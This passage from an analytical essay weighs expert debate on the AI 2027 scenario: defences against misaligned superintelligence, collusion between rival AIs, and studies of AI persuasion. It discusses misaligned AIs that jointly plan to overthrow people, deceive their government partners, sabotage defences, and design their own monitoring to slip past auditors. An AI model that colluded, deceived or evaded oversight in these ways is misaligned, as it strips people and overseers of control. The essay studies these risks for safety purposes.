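Lukas Finnveden replies that the result depends on who applies the pressure. A few nonprofits would probably not change OpenAI's behaviour, but the US government and most of civil society together might. OpenBrain's staff would have similar power over their AI if they all took defence seriously. Kokotajlo concedes that this would be different, but he expects the leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to worry. Davidson's test could therefore help a company that already suspects its AI, but it can't create that suspicion. The test would also miss any defence that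 the human experts hadn't thought of.

### Is a six-month lead too large?

Kokotajlo fears that a well-behaved AI six months behind the leader would lose. At Agent-4's speed, six months would bring as much progress in AI methods as about 26 years at the old rate, although AI 2027 expects research to run into limits before then. The leader might invent an attack that the other AI had never considered, or secretly sabotage its defences.

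Davidson's reply that physical defences take years to install anyway is about a different stage of the work. The attacker is also waiting for its factories and robots while defenders refit buildings, so the lead matters little if both sides are mostly waiting for construction. It could be decisive, though, if the AI found an attack that needed little construction and got past existing defences.

Demski thinks a superintelligence probably would find a better method than any people can describe. Nobody can test this claim, and people could use it to reject almost any proposed defence. Still, it is an argument for general protections such as air filters and isolated computers, which don't require defenders to guess the exact attack.

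### Would several misaligned AIs cooperate?

Having several AI developers helps only if their AIs don't join forces. Finnveden thinks several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow people and divide what they gain. In the scenario, Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI do this, and they overcome their mutual distrust by jointly designing Consensus-1 to carry out their bargain. If one side cheated during the switch to Consensus-1, it would have to fight both its rival and the part of its own computer network that already ran Consensus-1.

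Davidson asks why none of the AIs would betray the others to people for a reward. Suppose three AIs have a 90% chance of taking over together and would share everything equally. Each can expect 30% of the total (0.9 × ⅓), so one that cared only about its expected share would change sides for a credible offer of more than 30%. An AI that gained little from owning more than a modest amount would settle for much less. People's promises may also be more believable, because people have courts and contracts, while AIs plotting a takeover are already deceiving their partners in government.

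Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, objects that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which could break the deal once people were no longer useful to it. Finnveden doubts that people would offer AI a large share of all future resources, even if that would save them. He also thinks people would eventually be unable to judge which AI's accusations were true. Davidson's proposal therefore looks most useful early on, when the AIs are not too far beyond human understanding and at least one of them has modest goals.

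Having several AIs might not help even if they don't cooperate with each other. Demski points out that companies train AI with similar methods and data, so even hundreds of developers might produce the same kind of misalignment.

### Yudkowsky's question about existing defences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not read Buterin's post when he commented, objected to the general idea that defensive AI would stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked why, if defences arrive first, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of "AI-induced psychosis", the delusions some people have developed while talking to chatbots.

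His objection depends more on how people behave than on what technology can do. The lack of a market for protective lamps supports it. Buterin could answer that superintelligence would make defences so cheap that little foresight would be needed, but someone would still have to ask for them before the attack.

Some evidence now supports the kind of AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, though not for treating delusions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. This is a large effect for a conversation, so AI can help people resist false beliefs as well as spread them.

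### How well AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Some of these debaters later returned after eight hours of coaching based on the AI that had beaten them.

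| Persuader | Average change of opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

AI was also better at raising money for charity. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus, talking to AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while talking to a professional canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

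The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the partner's share of inaccurate claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

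This is a problem for an official who relies on a misaligned adviser. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, far too many to verify while chatting. Buterin proposes giving people their own AI to analyse what more powerful ones tell them. It could check claims as fast as the adviser made them, and he thinks it might be enough to protect politicians, civil servants and programmers at first. But Kokotajlo's objection applies here too. In the race ending, nobody has a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as Agent-5.

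#### Covert persuasion in everyday use

The experiment by Velez and colleagues is more reassuring about the general public. They built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

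The covert campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by only about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, although a more sensitive measure suggested a small real effect. Support moved by 21 points in another group, who used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

Covert persuasion achieved so little partly because basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, the chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, usually briefly, and four in ten users never saw a mention. Users who had more conversations that mentioned basic income were no more persuaded. The group as a whole also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

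The gap between 1 and 21 points probably exaggerates the difference in lasting influence, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later and found that AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

#### What this means for a trusted adviser

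A chatbot trying to change public opinion has to wait for people to mention politics or risk annoying them. Agent-5 doesn't have this problem with officials, who talk to it for hours a day and ask its advice on the decisions it is trying to influence. It can also repeat its arguments before their effect fades. Neither experiment tested months of open advice from an AI that had already proved useful, so the results don't rule out this part of the scenario.

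AI 2027 also doesn't rely on extraordinary powers of persuasion. It suggests that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. OpenBrain's leaders already want to believe that their AI is safe, and stopping would let China catch up. Every month without a disaster makes the people who are still worried look more foolish. Buterin's condition about public information could therefore fail without much manipulation by the AI.

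Outside checks would help more than teaching officials to resist clever arguments. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could ask it the same questions repeatedly and check whether its answers change. This should work on a company that secretly alters its chatbot, but it would work less well on a superintelligence that recognised the auditors' questions or had designed the audit, as Agent-5 largely designs OpenBrain's monitoring system.

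AI that corrects false beliefs has as much trouble reaching people as AI that spreads them. The people in the conspiracy trials had agreed to take part. A government that had stopped worrying about its AI would have little reason to seek out another AI to challenge that view.

### Several developers or one careful leader?

Buterin concludes that the world should avoid letting one developer get far ahead, because he thinks defence is unrealistic when that happens. He warns against American labs racing to beat China and against treating open-weight models as simply dangerous. He favours public AI projects that would spread access, but he doesn't want to speed up frontier AI just because the result would be open. He would prefer to slow it down through a treaty on the most advanced chips, with no exemption for armed forces.

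Buterin's plan requires the leading developers to stay close in capability. The 80,000 Hours interview with him discusses the worst case, in which somebody makes a sudden leap, such as a 100-fold gain in computing power. Whoever made the leap first could use it to make the next discoveries before anyone else, and then take over.

The rival plan is to give a careful developer enough of a lead to slow down. In the scenario's slowdown ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside oversight. The lead would give the developer time to make its AI safe. Kokotajlo expects this work to set a company back by more than three months, so in a close race the careful company would fall behind. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores such a race, with two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. The plan's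 drawback is that everyone would depend on one AI and on the few people who controlled it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful leader has a 60% chance of producing an aligned AI, while each of three rushed competitors has a 30% chance. If the competitors' chances are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.7³). But that AI would also have to protect people from the other two. If it could do so less than 91% of the time, the careful leader would be the better bet. If caution raised the leader's chance only to 40%, that threshold would fall to 61%. If the competitors used such similar methods that they all succeeded or failed together, the chance of getting an aligned AI from any of them would be only 30%.

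Davidson thinks Buterin's arguments for defence are a reason not to merge the leading projects, because if they stay separate, a single lab that solved alignment might be enough to protect everyone. Finnveden's and Demski's doubts count against keeping them separate, since AIs that share the same faults or cooperate with one another provide little protection. Nobody has good evidence about how closely the faults of different companies' AIs would match, so it is too early to be confident in either plan.

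The two camps agree on a good deal, even though their plans differ. Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI and wants countries to govern the development of AGI together. Both would welcome slower progress. An agreement that slowed every leading developer could allow time for safety work even if none of them were far ahead.

Armed forces can't put off the choice for as long, because they are already buying AI. Finnveden suggests that different military units could use AI from different companies, so that no single AI would control the whole force. The Pentagon's platform already offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, but only as office tools. Keeping several suppliers for weapons and command systems would cost more and make those systems harder to connect. Kokotajlo expects governments that are racing one another to refuse to accept these drawbacks.
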